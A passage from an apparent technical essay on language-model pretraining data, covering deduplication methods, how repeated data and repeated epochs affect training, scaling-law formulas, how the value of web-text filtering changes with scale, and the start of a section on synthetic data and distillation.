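The first tool finds exact repeats with a suffix array. It joins all the documents into one long sequence, takes the text from every position to the end, and sorts these suffixes alphabetically. The sorted list for "banana" is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that start with the same passage end up next to each other, so the neighbors "ana" and "anana" show that "ana" occurs twice. A single scan finds every repeated passage without comparing every pair of documents. When two documents share at least 50 consecutive tokens, the tool deletes the passage from one of them.

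The second tool uses MinHash to find near-copies, such as travel advertisements that differ only in the cities they name. It treats a document as the set of all its five-token sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number found in either. To estimate s cheaply, a hash function assigns each sequence a pseudo-random number, and the smallest number in each document serves as a fingerprint. Two documents have the same fingerprint with probability s. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 fingerprints per document in 450 groups of 20, and flagged a pair if all 20 agreed in at least one group. The probability of this is

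1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

which is over 99 percent for s = 0.8, about 30 percent for 0.7 and under 2 percent for 0.6. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs.

Exact matching marked 7.2 percent of the tokens in C4 as repeated, and 19.4 percent in RealNews, a corpus of news articles. The creators of both had already tried to remove duplicates. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) used a stricter rule, removing documents with a 100-character overlap, and kept only 21 billion of 178 billion tokens. The count of distinct tokens therefore depends on what counts as a copy. It may also depend on the model, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning in different words act more like exact copies as models become more capable.

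### What deduplication gains

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, for about two epochs each. After one epoch, they measured how much of the text each model generated without a prompt was in passages of 50 or more tokens copied from its training data. The share was 1.9 percent of tokens for the model trained on the original C4 and below 0.2 percent for the other two. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated data memorize less, and noted that no practical deduplication method catches every copy.

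Copies also distort the measurement of loss. In C4, 4.6 percent of held-out documents had a near-copy in the training text, as did 14.4 percent in RealNews. Transformer-XL, a 2019 model trained on a news corpus with similar overlap, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out examples with a copy in the training text and 23.6 on the rest. Its overall perplexity of 21.8 was therefore partly due to memorization.

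Deduplication reduced compute only modestly, since two epochs over a corpus 7 percent shorter take 7 percent less compute. On C4's original held-out text, the smaller models that Lee and colleagues trained had about the same perplexity with or without deduplication. On Wikipedia, exact deduplication lowered the larger model's perplexity by almost 3 points. The evidence from benchmarks is weaker. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 4.2-billion-parameter model for four epochs on their 21 billion strictly deduplicated tokens and found no improvement across 19 language tasks. They had better results on a noisier corpus, so the gain probably depends on how many copies earlier cleaning left.

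Developers adopted deduplication quickly. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), every known larger model with adequately documented training data used it, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. Developers made this change during the years that the historical efficiency estimates cover, but the formulas behind those estimates have no separate term for deduplication.

### When a small part repeats many times

The average number of copies poorly predicts how much repetition harms a model. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. The models saw 90 percent of these tokens once, and the other 10 percent came from a small subset repeated many times. When the subset was 0.1 percent of the total, repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did almost as badly as one with 340 million parameters.

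Repeating a larger subset a few times did much less harm, and so did repeating a tiny one many thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that repetition does the most harm when the subset is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough to use up much of its capacity. To support this, they found that the damage peaked about where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

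Repeated data harmed some abilities more than it harmed overall loss. When 3 percent of a model's training tokens came from the most harmful kind of repeated subset, its overall loss matched that of a model trained without repeated data that was at most 1.15 times smaller. Its ability to continue a paragraph repeated several times in its prompt matched that of a model three times smaller. The researchers linked this to damage in induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

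All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, far more than Chinchilla's rule recommends for the small ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with 20 tokens per parameter and measured the damage as lost compute. Again, 10 percent of the tokens came from a repeated subset. In the worst case, a 344-million-parameter model reached the same loss as a run without repeated data that used 67 percent as much compute. The most damaging number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a 34-million-parameter model to about 155 for the 344-million-parameter model.

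If the repeated tenth of the training tokens had taught the model nothing, the effect would have been equivalent to wasting about 10 percent of the compute. The actual effect was equivalent to wasting 33 percent, so the repeated tokens made the model worse. The exact percentage is uncertain because it relies on a curve fitted to only six clean runs.

### Repeating the whole corpus

Repeating all of the data equally does much less harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on C4, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. In one comparison at equal compute, they trained their largest model for either one pass over 178 billion tokens or four passes over 44 billion. The four-pass run ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher.

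To describe the diminishing value of repeats, they assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction 1 − δ of the pass before. With U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first pass, the effective data are

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U.

Writing R* for (1 − δ)/δ, and taking δ to be small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

D′ then replaces D in the scaling law. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. For a corpus of 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

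| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | – |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.36 |

The total never exceeds 1.64 trillion effective tokens, however many epochs the developer adds. The 40th epoch takes as much compute as the first but adds only 8 billion.

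The four-epoch figure is much more reliable than the 40-epoch one. The formula assumes that extra epochs never hurt, so Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra epochs clearly did. They also note that the formula badly underestimates the loss of some 44-epoch runs, which started to rise partway through training.

The value of R* also depends on the rest of the formula, which has a second discount for models too large for their corpus. Without that discount, the best-fitting R* is 2.9 and the fit is only slightly worse, explaining 74 percent of the variation in loss instead of 78. Forty epochs over 100 billion tokens would then be equivalent to 392 billion fresh tokens, about a quarter of the published formula's figure.

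### When repeats make a model worse

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* handles overfitting by charging for it separately. In the simplest version, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term. The last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. This law fits better than the effective-data formula, even on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published. It also leads to better choices of model size and number of epochs. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the effective-data formula led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Using the most detailed version of the new law led to 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which reached 17.7.

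In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text, so they did not have to choose a formula in advance. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With R* at 15.4, the effective-data formula puts this point at about 25 epochs. Of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The formula rules out this result.

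These results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition than small ones. With the corpus fixed at 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. But when the corpus grew in proportion to the model, it stayed near 4 on web text.

The order in which text is repeated also affects results. With the same text and the same number of epochs, showing a model each portion of the corpus several times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per epoch. The type of text matters too. Chai and Xiong found that code could be repeated for fewer epochs than prose. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated mathematical text can largely replace fresh mathematical text, but heavily repeated Wikipedia text cannot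 replace fresh Wikipedia text.

### Getting more from a fixed text

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorization by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at every update. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws*, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70 percent.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest they could reach was 3.75. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together, the loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

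An ensemble, a group of separately trained models that combine their predictions, improved on this. The estimated limit of the loss as the models grow in number and size was 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The 5.17 figure comes from extrapolating several fitted curves in succession. Without extrapolation, a single 1.4-billion-parameter model matched the standard recipe with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five matched it with 3.75 times as much. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by eight such models kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

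A larger saving came from continuing to train an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight such models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, together averaged 40.6 across three mathematics tests. One model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2. Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But about half of the eight models' improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated epochs, which the 73-billion-token run did not use. Tuning that run would probably have narrowed the gap.

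These methods use more compute to make up for having less text. Kim and colleagues usually trained ensemble members for twice as many epochs as single models, which meant 16 epochs for models with 1.4 billion parameters. Training five such models takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, the same compute would train a 1-billion-parameter model on 21 billion fresh tokens, about a hundred times as much distinct text, and would almost certainly produce a better model. The methods therefore help only developers who cannot get the extra text.

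That developer may be unable to express the gain as a multiple of compute, because an earlier training recipe may never reach the same loss, however much compute it uses. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked with 100 million tokens. Their fitted loss curve for the earlier recipe, which kept weight decay the same at every scale, fell to a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. By adjusting the settings to each run and using ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and under 3.20 with ten times as much.

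### Diffusion models and the value of a repeat

Most language models are autoregressive: they predict text from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, which change each time a passage is repeated. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens of C4. Using the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, they estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for autoregressive ones. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and the best autoregressive model for 50. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) similarly reports that diffusion models use data more than three times as effectively as autoregressive ones. With plenty of fresh text, however, diffusion models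 can need up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Later work attributes most of this advantage to weak baselines. Prabhudesai and colleagues had used the standard weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens and got these losses:

| Model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
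|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small difference in the last column does not show which model is better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise finds that the benefit comes mainly from randomly hiding tokens, and that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can match it. Hiding tokens still seems to help a little on top of these methods. Xu and colleagues added a second training objective with masked inputs to well-regularized autoregressive models, and estimate that it helped as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

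The reported savings vary with the baseline:

| Change in recipe | Reduction in text needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Much stronger weight decay | 2.1-fold | Kim and colleagues |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble of five | 3.75-fold | Kim and colleagues |
| Masked inputs on top of strong weight decay | 1.3-fold | Xu and colleagues |
| Diffusion instead of autoregressive training | More than 3-fold | *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* |

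The factors overlap and cannot simply be multiplied. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble totalling 18 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion, a tenfold saving in data. Most of these experiments used under 2 billion distinct tokens, thousands of times fewer than current large models use. Kim and colleagues found similar savings from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist at larger scales, but nobody has shown this for trillions of tokens.

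Several of the techniques are also old. Kim and colleagues point out that the best early models on Penn Treebank already relied on ensembles and strong regularization. Developers had less use for both once they could train on fresh text from the web.

### A property of the corpus and the recipe

The estimates of 15 and 500 for R* came from the same corpus, so R* is not a property of the text alone. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the value of a repeated token also varies with model size and the ratio of tokens to parameters. Effective data therefore measures how much a particular training recipe gains from a particular corpus.

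Suppose a new recipe raises R* from 15.4 to 500 and changes nothing else. A developer has enough compute to process 4 trillion tokens with a model of a given size. The effective-data formula gives:

| Corpus | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion distinct tokens, 40 epochs | 1.52 trillion | 3.85 trillion |
| 1 trillion distinct tokens, 4 epochs | 3.73 trillion | 3.99 trillion |

The larger corpus and the better recipe each multiply effective data by about 2.5 alone, but by only 2.6 together. They are substitutes because each addresses the declining value of repeated data, so whichever change comes first gets nearly all the credit. Chinchilla's rule and the text needed to follow it were complements, so the change that came second got all the credit. The Shapley value would divide the combined gain from the corpus and the recipe almost equally between them.

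### What raw token counts do to an efficiency estimate

Estimates of software progress that use raw token counts can be wrong in two opposite ways. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) traces the problem to the standard scaling law, which uses one symbol for both the number of examples seen and the number of distinct examples available.

The old recipe trains on 100 billion distinct tokens for 40 epochs, and its apparent data efficiency depends on which token count the estimate uses. Compared with training on fresh text, the model seems 2.6 times less efficient if the estimate uses the 4 trillion tokens processed, but 15 times more efficient if it uses the 100 billion distinct tokens.

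These errors produce a false trend when repetition changes over time. Many early language models trained repeatedly on small datasets, while later ones mostly trained on web text once. Counting tokens processed makes the early models look inefficient and exaggerates later progress. Counting distinct tokens, as Ho and colleagues did in their main analysis, makes the early models look too efficient and understates progress. Both errors reverse if developers return to heavy repetition, for instance because strict filtering leaves them little text. Deduplication, like filtering, also lowers the token count without making the model worse, so it shows up in the fit as algorithmic progress.

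Replacing D with effective data removes much of the error if the same R* is used for every model. Gains from a larger corpus then count as data gains, and gains from making better use of repeated data count as improvements in methods. But the split depends on which recipe is chosen as the reference. In the example above, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion distinct tokens multiplies effective data by 2.5 under the old recipe and by 1.04 under the new one.

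## What filtering is worth and whether its value lasts at scale

Filtering removes distinct pages from a corpus, not just duplicates. Losing them matters more in longer training runs, so a filter that gives a large gain in a short run may give a smaller gain, or a loss, in a long one.

### How web pages become a corpus

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of a modern pipeline that starts with the 200 billion documents Common Crawl collected before 2023 and ends with a corpus called DCLM-Baseline.

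The first step extracts readable text from each page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but specialized extraction programs do better. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the different versions and tested them on Core, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The model trained on text extracted by resiliparse scored 24.1, while the one trained on Common Crawl's version scored 20.7. Resiliparse produced 240 trillion tokens from the whole archive.

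The second step applies simple rules, which the team took from an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb. One rule drops pages that are not in English, and another drops pages with too many repeated lines or phrases. A third requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the" and "with", which lists of keywords often lack. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the same code on a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text remained:

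| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English rule alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and classifier | 2.1% |

The last row adds the remaining two steps, deduplication and a trained classifier. The classifier, a small program called fastText, scores a page from its words and pairs of neighboring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were labelled as good and came from a collection of instructions with model answers and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The rest were ordinary pages that had passed the rules. The team kept the 10 percent of remaining pages that the classifier scored highest. For the full archive, this left 3.8 trillion tokens.

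The choice of good examples for training the classifier had a large effect on scores. Models with 6.9 billion parameters had a Core score of 41.0 when this classifier filtered their data, and 35.7 when the classifier was trained to recognize Wikipedia articles instead. Keeping the top 20 percent of pages rather than the top 10 lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. Filters that needed more compute did no better. In a comparison with smaller models, asking a language model whether each page was helpful led to a score of 28.6, against 30.2 for fastText. Human judgements of quality were also a poor guide to which pages help a model.

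### What DataComp-LM measured

Finished models differ in more than their data, so Li and colleagues kept the model recipe fixed and changed only the corpus. They ran 416 experiments at five scales, from a 412-million-parameter model trained with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Further tests suggested that improvements from data were largely independent of the training settings.

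At 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the corpora scored as follows:

| Corpus | Core score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma-V1 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

The differences between the older and newer corpora are uncertain by a few points, because the filter behind DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 in this comparison and 41.0 in the classifier comparison at the same scale.

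The study's best-known figures come from comparisons with other developers' models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64 percent on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which scored 66 percent. A shorter run on 280 billion tokens beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with 7 times less compute.

Neither figure isolates the gain from data, because the recipes also differed. The longer run added code and mathematics to the web text and finished on a mixture with 30 percent mathematics. Llama 3 8B is also easy to beat on training compute, because Meta trained it on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, where additional tokens add little. The result against Llama 2 depends on the test. DCLM-Baseline led on MMLU, but Llama 2 led slightly on Core, by 49.2 to 48.9, and by 34.1 to 31.8 on the average of all 53 tasks in the study.

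Comparing two corpora that the team tested with the same recipe gives a better estimate. A model trained on 138 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on Core and 38.3 on MMLU, while a model trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3. Using DCLM-Baseline instead of FineWeb-Edu, which was also strictly filtered, was therefore worth slightly more than doubling compute.

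Gundlach and colleagues read the study as claiming a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline and as showing that most older web corpora lie within a factor of 3 of one another. The published scores allow a rough check. Training for twice as long raised the Core score by 3.2 points on FineWeb-Edu and by 4.8 points on DCLM-Baseline. At those rates, the 2.7-point gap between C4 and RefinedWeb is worth less than a doubling of compute, which is consistent with the factor of 3. DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 is 7 to 10 points, equivalent to a 3- to 9-fold gain. The tenfold figure is therefore slightly too high, and it also exceeds the factors of 6.6 and 7 in the study's headline results.

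Filters have kept improving. Nemotron-CC and other later corpora build on the DataComp-LM benchmark or its methods, and Gundlach and colleagues note that newer datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb (2025) could have a larger effect than older ones.

### What small runs can predict

Developers choose filters by testing them on small models, so the ranking of filters has to hold at larger scales. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a corpus and found that the ranking mostly held. Scores from 6.9-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those from 412-million-parameter models and 0.98 with those from 2.8-billion-parameter models.

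However, the benchmark's design removes the most likely reason for the ranking to change. The team gave larger models a larger share of the web to filter, so at every scale the raw pool held about 57 times as many tokens as the model would train on. A filter that kept 2 percent of the pool therefore always left enough text for about one pass. A frontier developer has only one web to filter, and a longer training run doesn't make it any larger. The correlations show that a good filter remains good when the supply of raw text grows with the training run, but they provide no evidence about what happens when the supply is fixed.

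### A constant multiplier or a different slope

The simplest scaling law with a quality term treats the gain as constant. Subramanyam and colleagues write the data penalty as B/(D^β Q^γ), which is the same as

B/(D · Q^(γ/β))^β.

Quality therefore multiplies the effective token count by Q^(γ/β). If each token of better text is worth k tokens of the old text, training on the better text with compute C gives the same loss as training on the old text with compute kC. The compute-equivalent gain is k at every compute budget, provided the developer has enough fresh text and retunes the model size.

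The formula was fitted using a small model trained on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4. In up to half of the text samples, half of the tokens were replaced with random ones. The fitted values were β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401, so a corpus with half of its samples damaged was worth about half as many clean tokens. The relationship held across a hundredfold range of corpus sizes. But the language experiments used only one model size, so they could not show whether bad text harms larger models less.

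Better data could instead change the slope of the scaling curve, so that the gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, which found that discarding the right examples can make performance improve exponentially with data instead of as a power law. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.28, each halving of the data penalty requires about 12 times as much data as the last, while under an exponential law it requires the same additional amount each time. A constant multiplier could not describe a filter with that effect. In practice, however, Gundlach and colleagues consider the differences between most text corpora moderate.

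Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, include both a change of slope and the cost of repetition. They studied models that learn to match pictures with captions, and described the error after n examples as

y = a·n^b + d.

Here a and d are constants, and b is negative. The better the data, the further b is below zero and the faster the error falls. Each repeat weakens the effect, so that on the (k+1)th pass

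b_(k+1) = b · (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats after which b has halved. They ranked 128 million picture-caption pairs by quality and fitted the formula separately to the top four tenths. The best tenth had b = −0.18 and the fourth-best had b = −0.10. With unlimited fresh pairs, these exponents would make the best tenth's advantage grow about sixfold for every tenfold increase in training. But the supply was limited, and after about four passes over the best tenth, another pass taught the model less than a first look at the fourth-best.

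The best filter therefore depended on the length of training. According to the fitted curves, it was best to keep the top 10 percent for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. Direct tests of a popular filter, which kept about a tenth of the pairs, showed the same pattern. The filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 points in a run of 128 million examples. After about 450 million, when the model had seen each remaining pair roughly 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

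The crossover point may not apply to text. These models learn by comparing pictures with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. Goyal and colleagues point out that repeated data might therefore lose value much more slowly in a larger pool.

### A filter that wins and then loses

Some invented numbers show how the same reversal could happen with language models. Suppose a web crawl holds 1 trillion distinct tokens after the simple rules. A strict classifier keeps the best 100 billion, and each of these is worth three ordinary tokens. A developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on one corpus or the other, repeating the text as needed. With the usual discount for repeats (R* = 15.4), the effective data in ordinary tokens are:

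| Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Loose corpus | Strict corpus | Gain from strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.10 trillion | 0.30 trillion | 3.0 |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1.00 trillion | 2.34 trillion | 2.4 |
| 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.73 trillion | 4.55 trillion | 1.3 |
| 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²³ | 10.6 trillion | 4.92 trillion | 0.35 |

The compute-equivalent gain in the last column falls from 3 to well below 1, although the filter and text quality stay the same. The strict corpus can never be worth more than 4.92 trillion ordinary tokens. The loose corpus overtakes it after about 5.3 trillion tokens have been processed, which takes 53 passes over the strict text.

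The crossover depends heavily on how fast repeated text loses its value. With R* at 2.9, the lower of the two published fits, the loose corpus becomes better than the strict one at 1.15 trillion tokens, after fewer than 12 passes over the strict text.

A developer would avoid the loss in the bottom row by loosening the filter. For a long training run, the best corpus might be the top 30 or 50 percent of pages. Filtering can therefore still help at a budget where a given strict filter no longer does, but the gain shrinks as the best filter becomes looser.

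### Two tests with language models

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested a case much like the second row of the table. They trained models on the same total number of tokens, using either one pass over RefinedWeb text or ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text, which is the top tenth of RefinedWeb. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results on Core at every compute budget they tried, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens.

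The result depended on increasing weight decay. For the largest model, ten passes over the strict text gave a Core score of 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. A single pass over ten times as much strict text would have been better still, at 55.0. Part of the filter's lasting value therefore comes from the higher weight decay, which makes repetition less harmful. Fang and colleagues expect the advantage to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, because a developer could repeat RefinedWeb a few times instead of DCLM-Baseline many times.

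Mohri and colleagues studied that situation by asking how low the loss could go on a fixed sample of the web with unlimited compute. They made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, trained models of several sizes on each for many epochs, and tuned weight decay throughout. They measured average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts.

Unfiltered web text was the worst training data when compute was low, but with enough compute, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version. Larger models reached that point sooner. A 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens.

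The larger models even learned from text that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Adding new web pages with their words in random order gave a 330-million-parameter model a lower final loss than training on the original sample alone, unless the added text was eight times the size of the sample. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together. Adding random strings of letters did little lasting harm to larger models.

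Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text in separate components without disturbing those it uses for good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with r components that learns k unrelated tasks. If r is at least k, the model can learn every task perfectly, apart from random noise. If r is smaller, it can learn only the r strongest patterns, so common bad text can prevent it from learning useful but rarer material.

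Strict filtering also has a larger downside as models grow, because larger models benefit more from additional text. Xu and colleagues found that having less distinct text increased loss more for larger models, whereas the standard scaling law predicts the same increase for every size. A filter can therefore look better when tested on a small model than it would on a large one, because junk harms the small model more and having less text harms it less.

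Despite these results, a model of any size would still learn errors from false statements that look like reliable ones. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. Pages supporting the correct answer were more than ten times as common as pages contradicting it, so this kind of harm is probably rare.

Using loss as the measure may also favor raw text. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without lowering loss on high-quality text. A filter might therefore still help on knowledge tests after its advantage in loss disappears.

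### What happens at the frontier

The whole unfiltered web will probably beat filtered text only at far more compute than today's largest training runs use. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on 2 billion tokens and ten epochs on 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend, assuming that model size also grows, and estimated that all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less. The projection is very uncertain, since the ten-epoch run on 10 billion tokens used only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It also compares only no filtering with moderate filtering. Moderate filtering should overtake strict filtering at much lower compute, because the strictly filtered corpus runs out first.

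The RefinedWeb rules would leave about 31 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. A current run of 36 trillion tokens, the length of Qwen3's, would therefore go through the RefinedWeb-filtered corpus just over once and DCLM-Baseline roughly nine or ten times. Those are nearly the proportions in the second row of the invented example, where a threefold gain shrinks to 2.4, or to 1.1 if repeats lose their value quickly. At this length, a strict filter probably still helps, but less than it did in the small runs developers used to choose it.

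The strongest argument that the gains from filtering will last is that developers don't have to choose between a strict corpus and a loose one. Fang and colleagues set the number of copies of each page by its quality, from none for the worst pages to as many as five for the best. When they trained on 138 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 280 billion, this raised the Core score from 34.1 to 41.2. They also found that the benefit of filtering survives repetition better when a model trains on many tokens per parameter, as most released models now do.

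Apart from the greater tolerance of large models, the strongest reason to doubt that filtering keeps its value at scale is that there is less good text than token counts suggest. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as many web files, the share of near-copies rose from 33 to 83 percent. Small experiments usually miss this duplication, because a small random sample of a huge corpus contains few copies of the same page. Training on such a sample gave a 7-billion-parameter model a Core score of 44.4. A sample of the same size with the full corpus's level of duplication gave 34.1, about the same as C4 in *DataComp-LM*. Removing the copies from the whole corpus before sampling raised the score only to 41.7, because the pages with the most copies tended to be the better ones.

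These effects make it risky to apply a data gain from small runs, such as the 12-fold gain between the 2019 and 2025 corpora, directly to frontier models. Small experiments understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but they are more likely to overstate the gain from strictly filtering a fixed supply of text. That gain would hold or grow at the frontier only if developers could find or make more text of the same quality, or if filtering steepened the scaling curve enough to outweigh the weaker returns from repeated text.

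## Synthetic data and distillation as data, method or borrowed compute

A developer who runs short of good web pages can have a language model write more training text. This generator may have taken far more compute to train than the model that learns from its text. If the learner then performs well with little training compute of its own, the improvement could count as better data, a better method, or compute borrowed from the generator's training.

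### Three ways to learn from another model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary training shows a model only which token came next, while a teacher supplies a probability for every possible token. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words. For the last word of "the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and somewhat lower ones to "future" and "story". A student can therefore learn several reasonable endings from one sentence. The team started DistilBERT as a copy of every second layer of BERT, which gave it half as many layers. They then trained it on BERT's own corpus, mainly to match BERT's probabilities.

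Microsoft's Phi models popularized another technique, training on text that a model writes in the style of textbooks and exercises. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They drew random keywords from Common Crawl and prompted Mistral-7B to write textbooks on those topics for various audiences. Chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. Only the topics came from the web, so Mistral-7B supplied the explanations.

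Rephrasing keeps the content of a web page and changes the wording. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses a generator to rewrite each page as a Wikipedia article, which shortens the average page from 1,243 tokens to 708. Random sampling gives a different article each time, so one page can yield many versions. Every training batch mixes these versions with the original pages.

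### What DistilBERT cost

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites a result that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The 97 percent comes from GLUE, a set of nine language tasks on which DistilBERT scored 77.0 and BERT 79.5. This figure makes DistilBERT look a little better than it should, because an older model, ELMo, already scored 68.7. DistilBERT kept about 77 percent of BERT's lead over ELMo.

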